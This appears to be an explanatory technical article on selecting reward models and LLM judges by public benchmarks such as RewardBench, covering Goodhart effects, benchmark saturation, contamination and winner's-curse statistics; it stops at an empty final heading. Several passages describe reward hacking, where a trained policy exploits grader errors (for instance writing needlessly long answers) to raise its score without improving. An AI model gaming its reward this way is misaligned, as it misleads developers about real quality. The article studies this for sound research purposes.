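# Choosing AI Graders by Public Benchmark: Second-Order Goodhart Effects

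## Graders, grader benchmarks and two layers of Goodhart's law

A grader is an automatic system that scores or ranks the outputs of an AI model. Developers use graders in training, to determine which responses to reinforce, and in testing, where human experts would be too slow or too expensive. Some graders are reward models, which learn from human preferences to give each response a numerical score. Others are LLM judges, which are language models that assess responses by commenting on them, scoring them or choosing between them.

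Developers compare graders using grader benchmarks, which are test sets where the better and worse responses are already known. *RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was the first benchmark and public leaderboard for reward models, and others followed. A high rank is an obvious reason to pick a grader, which makes it an obvious target for people who build graders.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. The law can apply at two levels here: a model in training may get higher scores from its grader without improving at the task, and the grader's builders may raise its benchmark score without making it a better grader. Three claims about these effects are easy to confuse: that graders overfit their benchmarks, that benchmark scores poorly predict how a grader will perform in use, and that choosing graders by those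 scores makes the models trained with them exploit grader errors more. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

### How a reward model learns

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

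The reward model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ for prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

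Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average loss over the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred. If the model scores it one point higher than the other response, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the loss. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

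### How developers use the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N: sample N responses and keep the one the grader scores highest. This leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning goes further and updates the model, called the policy, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

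The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Liu, Shi and Sun say the penalty guards against the policy drifting away and exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Some developers omit it, as in the reinforcement learning runs on an NVIDIA model in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

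### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own, only a prompt. The reward-modeling prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare both assistants' answers with it, correct their mistakes, and then weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists known biases of LLM judges: a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the answers, and favoritism toward models similar to the judge.

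Developers can also train a judge, often called a generative reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a large Qwen model to reason through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. During training, the judge received a higher reward when its scores were closer to the ground-truth scores. Comparing every pair among 16 responses would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16. It ran each comparison in both orders to offset position bias.

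For long or technical work, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to grade AI agents that try to replicate machine learning papers. Each rubric is a tree. The judge marks every leaf as pass or fail, each parent node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the final score. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total.

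### Scoring the grader

The standard measure for a reward model is pairwise accuracy. The benchmark supplies a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, the grader scores both, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the chosen response scores higher. Guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by putting one correct response among three wrong ones in most of the test, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The size of the margin doesn't affect accuracy, so a grader that scores the right answer slightly higher gets the same credit as one that scores it much higher.

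Rubric judges make yes-or-no decisions, so their benchmarks measure agreement with human experts. Macro-F1 averages the judge's F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right with the share of true cases it catches. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

### The chain of proxies

Between a human judgment and a finished policy stands a row of substitutes, each in place of the one before.

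| Link | How the two ends can come apart |
|---|---|
| Human judgment to benchmark labels | Annotators disagree, and the items cover only some kinds of prompt |
| Benchmark labels to benchmark score | A finite set of items gives a noisy average |
| Benchmark score to chosen grader | Second-order Goodhart effect: builders and users tune and choose graders by the score |
| Chosen grader to grader score | New outputs differ from the benchmark's responses |
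| Grader score to trained policy | First-order Goodhart effect: the policy optimizes against the grader |

The familiar first-order effect appears as reward hacking, in which a policy scores higher because of the grader's errors without getting better at the real task. Overoptimization is optimization past the point where true quality starts to fall while the grader's score keeps rising. The second-order effect occurs in the choice of grader, before any policy has trained.

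Charles Goodhart's original remark, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways for this to happen:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
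- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

They model the regressional case as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measure and $G$ the goal. Picking the largest $M$ tends to pick both a large $G$ and a large error, so the true value is predictably below the measured one. This happens with any inexact measure, so it applies both to the response that wins a best-of-N draw and to the grader that tops a leaderboard.

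The causal variant also appears at both levels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) imagine a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a builder who adds training data in the style of a benchmark's prompts may raise a grader's benchmark score without improving its grading elsewhere. In the adversarial variant, the manipulation is deliberate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to do this to a grader, but a human builder who wants the top rank more than a good grader can do it to a benchmark.

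The two effects do not necessarily compound, meaning that selecting graders by a benchmark does not always cause more reward hacking than choosing them without it. Suppose a grader tops a leaderboard partly through luck on the test items. Its users get a worse grader than advertised, but it may still be better than the one they would have picked without the benchmark, and their policy may hack it less. For selection to make hacking worse, a benchmark must favor graders with errors that a policy can exploit. For example, if the benchmark's labels reward length, the winning grader will tend to score long answers higher, and the policy will learn to write needlessly long ones. Testing for compounding requires comparing policies trained on graders chosen in different ways, so a single bad run is not enough. *R-Align* (2026), for instance, describes two graders with similar benchmark scores, one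 of which led its policy to collapse. This result bears on whether scores predict training outcomes, but it does not show whether choosing by score did any harm.

### Three routes from benchmark to grader

A benchmark can shape a grader most directly when the grader is trained on the benchmark's items. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident because a public preference dataset contains benchmark prompts or close copies of them.

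A builder who never trains a grader on a benchmark's items can still tune it to the benchmark by trying several data mixtures or settings, keeping whichever scores best, and repeating. Each round passes a little information about the test set into the grader, a process called adaptive overfitting. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) openly reports using RewardBench 2 to choose network size, depth, attention heads, dropout, learning rate, batch size and other settings, then keeping the selected configuration for all other benchmarks. Its RewardBench 2 score is therefore partly a result of the search, and its scores elsewhere are cleaner evidence. This practice is not irregular, since Ai2 encouraged researchers to let the original leaderboard "inform their experimental design decisions" when it launched.

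The remaining route is choosing among finished graders. Since nobody alters a grader, the only distortion is the winner's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring candidate to be worse than its score suggests. It grows with the number of candidates and the noise in the test. An auditor needs to know which route distorted the score, because the remedies differ. A search of the training data can reveal contamination, but it can't reveal whether a builder used the benchmark score to tune the grader or a user chose the grader with the highest score.

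### Developers who cite benchmark scores

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares DeepSeek-V3 with versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RewardBench. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, or 89.6 with a majority vote over six judgments, and the best Claude version scored 88.7. DeepSeek cited these results as its reason for using the model, with voting, to grade its own answers to open-ended questions during training.

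The team behind Apertus, a Swiss open language model, chose an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to score responses on uncontroversial topics. *Apertus* (2025) notes that it "ranks highly on reward model benchmarks" and cites a paper by the reward model's own developers. The model also ranks first, with a score of 84.1, in an independent table published by Malik and colleagues. However, Malik and colleagues advise against simply taking the top model for reinforcement learning, and recommend applying its training recipe to one's own setup.

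Leaderboard rank may also influence people who never explain their choice of grader. Among the five reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the most downloaded is an earlier Skywork model that topped RewardBench at its release. This is weak evidence, because that model is also small and easy to run.

During training, NVIDIA tracked its generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on an internal validation set. The model improved steadily on all three, and NVIDIA then used it to train the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model whose grader used the same base model and much the same recipe. If that recipe has a systematic error, both policies were trained against graders that share it. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the e-commerce company Shopee relied instead on an in-house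 evaluation set, where its grader beat a baseline, and froze the grader before reinforcement learning began.

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the most candid account. It compares the company's reward model with three others on three public benchmarks (RewardBench, RMB and PPE) and on a private set of Chinese preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE (objective average) | Private Chinese set |
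|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.00 | 59.83 | 60.64 | 50.46 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.10 | 64.57 | 63.62 | 59.95 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.32 | 73.98 | 69.09 | 61.11 |
| Qwen2.5-RM-72B | 91.59 | 68.71 | 69.85 | 61.27 |

The top model on RewardBench ranks third on each of the other three benchmarks, and the model ranked last there leads RMB by five points. The Qwen developers suggested that overoptimization on one benchmark may trigger Goodhart's law. The table is consistent with this, but it would look much the same if the benchmarks measured different skills. The developers also said that, in their experience, a grader with a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy. They published no figures for this, so the claim rests on their account of experiments they ran.

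### Benchmarks that users build for themselves

Some users build a small benchmark from the task they need graded instead of choosing a grader from a general public leaderboard. To pick a judge for PaperBench, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI built JudgeEval by having people grade partial replications of five papers by hand against the rubrics. OpenAI's o1 model reached an F1 score of 0.84 and cost $830 per paper, while the smaller o3-mini reached 0.83 and cost $66. They chose o3-mini, but acknowledged that it is less accurate than an expert and called for tests with submissions designed to fool it.

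OpenAI validated the grader for HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, in a similar way. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the validation file holds 29,511 responses that physicians judged against 34 shared criteria. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and the later study got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured the physicians against one another on the same file and got 0.672, below the 0.698 of its own grader, Gemma-4-31B. A grader that tracks the average opinion will agree with each physician more often than physicians agree among themselves, so the higher score doesn't mean the graders are better than doctors.

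Two graders this close in agreement can still give quite different marks. Gemma-4-31B scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI's own published result, and 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard subset. *MeditronFO* attributes the gap to leniency on criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. The validation file contains only criteria shared across conversations. Yet conversation-specific criteria made up 85% of the total in the grading for *Does the Citation Matter?*, so a user-built benchmark can also leave out most of what a grader has to mark.

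Other teams have picked judges this way for law, finance and medicine. *PLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark, used whichever of three models correlated best with human experts. *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, found o4-mini and GPT-4.1 almost equal (kappa 0.603 and 0.605, against 0.589 between two experts) and chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, fixed its main metric and selection rule before comparing any graders, which ruled out choosing a metric to suit a preferred grader.

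These choices involve much less selection than a leaderboard does. The users compared a handful of candidates, while Malik and colleagues ranked more than a hundred, and the candidates' makers could not tune on the items beforehand. This advantage fades once the items are published, as HealthBench's validation file now is, because anyone can then tune a grader on them.

Frontier labs disclose little about how they choose graders for their own training runs. OpenAI has described its PaperBench and HealthBench graders in detail, but these are judges for published evaluations, not the reward models used to train its products. Most documented cases of choosing graders for training come from developers who release their model weights. These cases show that some developers choose graders by public benchmark, but not how common the practice is at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

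## What the public grader benchmarks test and how quickly they saturated

A benchmark score depends on the test's design as well as on the grader. The details that matter when judging a ranking are where the prompts and labels come from, how many responses each item offers, what score guessing would earn, how large each subset is, and how the designers average the subsets. This section starts with the original RewardBench because later benchmarks address its weaknesses.

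### The original RewardBench

Ai2 assembled RewardBench in March 2024, almost entirely from existing test sets. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four main sections:

- Chat (358 pairs): answers of clearly different quality, often from models of different strength.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs): mostly items from LLMBar, a test set for LLM judges. In many of them the rejected response is polished but answers a different request.
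- Safety (740 pairs): refusals against harmful answers to dangerous requests, and helpful answers against refusals of harmless requests that only sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs): correct code against buggy code, and correct math solutions against flawed ones.

The labels mostly follow from how Ai2 built the pairs, with added human checks. This can let a grader pick the right response by using a shortcut. According to the leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face, the chosen response in the easiest chat subset averages 2,283 characters and the rejected one 646, so a grader that prefers longer answers would score well. It would do badly on one of LLMBar's adversarial subsets, where the chosen response averages 735 characters and the rejected one 1,623. Each math pair contains a person's correct solution and a language model's flawed one, so a grader could choose correctly by recognizing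 who wrote the solution, without checking the math.

The four sections carry equal weight, so Chat counts as much as Reasoning even though it has a quarter as many pairs. Ai2's original formula also included Prior Sets, a group of older preference test sets, at half weight. According to the leaderboard's notes, the lower weight was "to avoid gamification" by builders who train on the matching training data, so Ai2 expected some builders to aim at the score. Many later papers drop Prior Sets, which makes their figures higher than Ai2's. ArmoRM, an early leader, scored 89.0 in Ai2's paper and 90.4 in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which averages only the four main sections.

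*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) both describe the original RewardBench incorrectly, swapping the sizes of its Safety and Reasoning sections. The second paper dates from November 2026, so researchers still test new graders on this benchmark more than two years after its release.

### Four benchmarks from October 2024

Four research groups released alternatives in October 2024. Each changed something different about the test.

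In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the clues a grader gets when one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one. For most items, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response. They produced each response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compared every right version with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. The best grader at launch averaged 70.1%, and a leading reward model got 46.6% on hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

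*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a grader can recognize a correct answer to a difficult question. Tan and colleagues sampled GPT-4o's answers to hard exam, puzzle, math and coding questions, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This produced 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Only 42 pairs are about coding, so one coding pair moves that subset's score by 2.4 points. Because GPT-4o wrote the answers, the test may be unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same problem with a second set built from its own answers, where its accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs.

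JudgeBench's 50% baseline for random guessing can be too high for LLM judges. The benchmark shows them each pair twice, in both orders, and gives no credit if the verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed independently each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. Reward models score each response separately, so they can't lose points this way. This may partly explain why several trained judges fell below 50% while the five reward models scored between 59% and 64%.

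*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. The second uses 2,555 prompts from benchmarks with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. A "naive verbosity" control got 46% on the checkable pairs, against 69% for the best grader, so length is little help there. The votes are noisier because each records one person's opinion. Ai2 put the maximum accuracy for some older preference sets at 60–70% because annotators disagree, so a low score on such data does not necessarily mean a bad grader.

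*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 kinds of real-world use. It tests graders on pairs of responses and on best-of-N lists, where the grader must rank the best response above all the others. Scores are much lower when there are more choices. In *RM-OPD* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 77.7% on RMB's pairs and 59.7% on its lists, averaged over safety and code prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Labels | Size | Choices (score by chance) | Overall score |
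|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing test sets | Construction of the pairs, plus human checks | 2,985 pairs | 2 (50%) | Average of four sections, originally with Prior Sets at half weight |
| RM-Bench | Existing test sets | Unit tests, known answers and human checks | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | 2 (50%) | Average of four domains |
| RMB | Real user chats | LLM judge | 25,845 instances | 2 (50%), or a list (lower) | Pairwise and best-of-N scores |
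| JudgeBench | Hard exam, puzzle, math and coding sets | Automatic answer checks | 350 pairs | 2 (50%, but see above for judges) | Share of all pairs |
| PPE | Chatbot Arena chats; five existing benchmarks | User votes; automatic answer checks | 16,038 pairs; 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | 2 (50%) for accuracy | Separate preference and correctness scores |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unseen user prompts | Different method in each domain | 1,865 prompts | 4 (25%), except in Ties | Unweighted average of six domains |

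### How RewardBench 2 works

Most earlier benchmarks reuse prompts that developers also use to test finished models, which makes leaks into training data more likely. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They checked the prompts against 20 common evaluations and found no overlap. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865.

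| Domain | Items | What the grader must do | How the designers set the labels | Value of one item, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot factual errors | Agreement between two LLM judges | 0.04 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Checking programs | 0.10 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | 0.09 |
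| Safety | 450 | Prefer proper refusals and proper help | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check | 0.04 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject off-topic answers | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 0.03 |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | Written and checked by hand | 0.16 |

Outside Ties, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, which by itself lowers scores compared with choosing between two answers. A grader that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 94% of the time would rank it above all three on $0.94^3 = 83\%$ of items if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster on hard prompts, so the drop would probably be smaller, but the same grader can still score several points lower than it would with two answers.

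Ties works differently because its questions have several correct answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a grader should score all seven colors above every wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be wider than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. Otherwise, a policy trained on the grader's scores might learn to answer "red" every time.

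The final score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so Ties counts as much as Focus even though it has about a fifth as many items. Ties, Math and precise instruction following together contain 24% of the items but make up half the score. This weighting can change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7, but if every item counted equally, Gemini would score 80.4 and QRM 83.0. Gemini's lead in the official average comes from precise instruction following (61.9 against 37.2) and math (89.8 against 70.0), two of the smaller domains. Neither average is wrong, but someone who needs a grader for ordinary chat has little reason to base the choice on the 343 items in those two domains.

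Malik and colleagues also asked each LLM judge both to choose among the four answers and to rate each one, then reported whichever result was better. This gives LLM judges a slight advantage over reward models, which got only one attempt.

### Two years of scores

By the benchmark's launch in March 2024, Ai2 had tested just over 30 graders, and Starling-RM-34B ranked first. Starling's scores below come from Ai2's June 2024 paper, and the other graders' scores come from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. All the averages exclude Prior Sets.

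| Grader | Released or leading | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | March 2024 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| ArmoRM-8B | June 2024 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | June 2024 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | September 2024 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

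The top score rose 11 points in six months. The Chat section contributed nothing to the rise because the leader at launch already scored 96.9 there. More than three-quarters of it came from the Chat Hard section, where 319 of the 456 pairs are adversarial items from LLMBar. A developer could therefore achieve most of the gain by improving on one kind of adversarial item.

By 2025 the best open reward models scored about 95. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and warned that many of the top models had unintentionally been trained on contaminated data.

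RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, and leading graders scored 20 or more points lower on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash led at launch, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025), and scores 77.7 in Malik and colleagues' later table. The Skywork model that the Apertus team chose has the top score in that table, 84.1. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports 85.0 for an LLM judge with a structured evaluation procedure. The aggregator page Wizwand's *reward modeling* lists a score of 92.1 but names no model, so the score is weak evidence. A Stanford database of benchmark responses covers 188 graders and marks RewardBench 2 as not saturated.

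Progress on RewardBench 2 has thus been slower than on the original, at least among graders with a named score. However, the frontier models near the top of Malik and colleagues' table, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so the table can't show how much room for improvement the benchmark leaves current models.

Papers also calculate RewardBench 2 scores differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) averages five subsets instead of six, so its scores shouldn't be ranked with six-subset scores.

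The other benchmarks have also saturated. The best RM-Bench score was 70.1 in October 2024, and *Skill-RM* lists a score of 92.8. On JudgeBench, the best reward model score has risen from 64.3 to 80.0, and an LLM judge in the same paper scores 85.2.

### Why scores fell on RewardBench 2

The scores by domain suggest that graders' overfitting to the original benchmark explains only part of the 20-point fall. Three domains of RewardBench 2 are successors to parts of the original, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has scores on all of them.

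| Skill | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 91.9 | 94.2 |
| Rejecting off-topic answers (Chat Hard, then Focus) | 91.4 | 93.2 |
| Reasoning (math and code, then math only) | 96.1 | 70.5 |

The grader did slightly better in two of the three, despite new prompts and twice as many choices, which suggests it hadn't mainly memorized the old prompts. Most of the fall came from math and skills the original didn't test, especially precise instruction following, where the grader scored 40.3.

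The math scores are more suspect. Graders could use the author's style as a clue in the old math pairs, and Tan and colleagues thought contamination had probably inflated those scores too. The new pairs compare model-written solutions with each other. But the questions also differ, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure the size of either effect.

### Signs that the benchmark had become a target

Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench for outside graders and for reward models they had trained themselves. The scores were less correlated among the outside graders. The team suggested this might reflect "metric capture", meaning that the outside graders had been built to score well on the first version, while the team's own models had not.

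A narrower range of scores could produce the same pattern. Correlations shrink when every candidate is good, and the outside graders were mostly well-known models with high scores. Malik and colleagues' own models varied much more. Across the 17 for which they published scores on several benchmarks, the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97. But the researchers had deliberately made three of the 17 bad by training them on flipped preferences. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.90, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes falls from 0.89 to about 0.46. High correlations between benchmarks may therefore show only that they all separate broken graders from working ones, which helps little in choosing between two good graders.

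*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) surveyed 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes worsened and sometimes stayed the same.

| Grader | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 57.8 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
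| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 |

The second grader leads on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RMB, but trails by more than six points on RM-Bench, which penalizes graders for being influenced by style. As with the Qwen developers' comparison, either tuning to RewardBench or a difference in the skills tested could explain this. *Skill-RM* reports a similar reversal between two versions of one method, with the larger model doing better on JudgeBench but worse on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

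Ceiling effects and label errors would also weaken the link between score and quality among the top graders. A grader at 95 has only five points left to gain, and some of the remaining items may have the wrong label. If 3% of labels were wrong, a perfect grader would score 97, and a grader could score higher only by agreeing with wrong labels. Small differences between the leaders would then be weak evidence of a difference in quality, even if no builder had tuned a grader to the test.

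The survey has stronger evidence that the leading models share origins. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. That base model came from Skywork's own earlier series, and the survey introduces the successor to that series, so the company had an interest in finding the field stagnant. Still, the overlap means that someone who replaces the top-ranked grader with the fifth may get many of the same errors.

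Shared training data may carry an old benchmark's influence into a new one. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two datasets, Ai2's Tulu data and a Skywork dataset that they describe as selected from existing data to achieve high scores on existing benchmarks.

| Training data | Focus | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 93.7 | 62.9 |
| Tulu | 71.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the Skywork data gave a 22-point lead on Focus but an 11-point deficit on Factuality. Focus's designers made its wrong answers with LLMBar's method of altering the prompt, so the data may teach graders to notice off-topic answers in general, or to recognize answers made by that method. Telling these apart would take off-topic answers from another source, such as a policy's own mistakes. Testing on unseen prompts isn't enough if the wrong answers are made the same way.

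## Estimating how much of the top score comes from picking the top

The winner's curse inflates the top score on a leaderboard even when nobody tunes a grader to the benchmark and no test items leak. A user can estimate the inflation from the number of items, the number of graders compared, and how much the graders' true abilities vary.

### Separating skill from luck

A benchmark's items are a sample of the items its designers could have collected. Let $G_i$ be the accuracy grader $i$ would have on all of those items, and $M_i$ its accuracy on the $n$ items in the test. Then

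$$M_i = G_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad s_\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{G_i(1-G_i)}{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the sampling error and $s_\varepsilon$ is its standard deviation, known as the standard error. At 80% accuracy on 1,865 items, the size of RewardBench 2, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1865}$, or 0.93 points.

Suppose the graders' true scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s_G$, and their errors are normal, independent and equally large. The expected true score of a grader, given its measured score, is then

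$$\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid M_i] = \mu + \frac{s_G^2}{s_G^2 + s_\varepsilon^2}\,(M_i - \mu)$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between graders. If it is 0.8, a grader that scores ten points above the mean has a true score eight points above it, on average. The same formula applies to the winner, because once all the measured scores are known, coming first adds no information about the winner's true score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove a version of this result and note that it matches the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

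The winner's measured lead grows with the number of graders, $K$. If $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner leads the mean by $\kappa_K\sqrt{s_G^2+s_\varepsilon^2}$ on average. Multiplying this lead by the share of the variance that is noise gives the expected overstatement:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{win}} - G_{\text{win}}] = \kappa_K\,\frac{s_\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{s_G^2+s_\varepsilon^2}}$$

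The value of $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for 4 graders, 1.77 for 16 and 2.68 for 166.

### Worked numbers

A field of 166 graders is realistic for a public leaderboard, since Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 and the Stanford database covers 188. If all 166 were equally good, the winner would still score about 2.5 points (2.68 × 0.93) above the mean by luck alone.

Now suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. On 1,865 items, measured scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the winner leads the mean by 5.9. About 82% of that lead is real, so the winner's true lead is 4.9 points and its score is about 1 point too high. On a 154-item subset, roughly the size of RewardBench 2's precise instruction following domain, the standard error rises to 3.2 points. The winner then leads by 10.2 points, but only 28% of that lead is real, so its true lead is 2.8 points and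 its score is about 7 points too high.

| Graders compared | 1,865 items, all equally good | 1,865 items, true spread of 2 points | 154 items, all equally good | 154 items, true spread of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 166 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

Each entry is the expected overstatement of the winner's score, in points. With a true spread of 2 points, increasing the number of graders from 4 to 166 multiplies the overstatement by 2.6, while reducing the number of items from 1,865 to 154 multiplies it by 7. A user who picks a grader by its score on one small domain should therefore discount that score much more than they would discount an overall average.

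Choosing the top grader is still reasonable because, under these assumptions, the grader with the highest measured score also has the highest expected true score. Even on 154 items, it beats the average grader by 2.8 points, though users should expect a lower score than the leaderboard shows. The ranking by expected true score can differ from the leaderboard if some scores are noisier than others, or if some graders had more attempts, as the LLM judges did on RewardBench 2.

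RewardBench 2's official score is also noisier than a plain average over its 1,865 items, because it gives equal weight to six domains of very different sizes. For a grader with 80% accuracy in every domain, the standard error is 1.1 points instead of 0.93. In Malik and colleagues' published table, the top grader scores 84.1 and the next 82.1. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

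### Shared items and related graders

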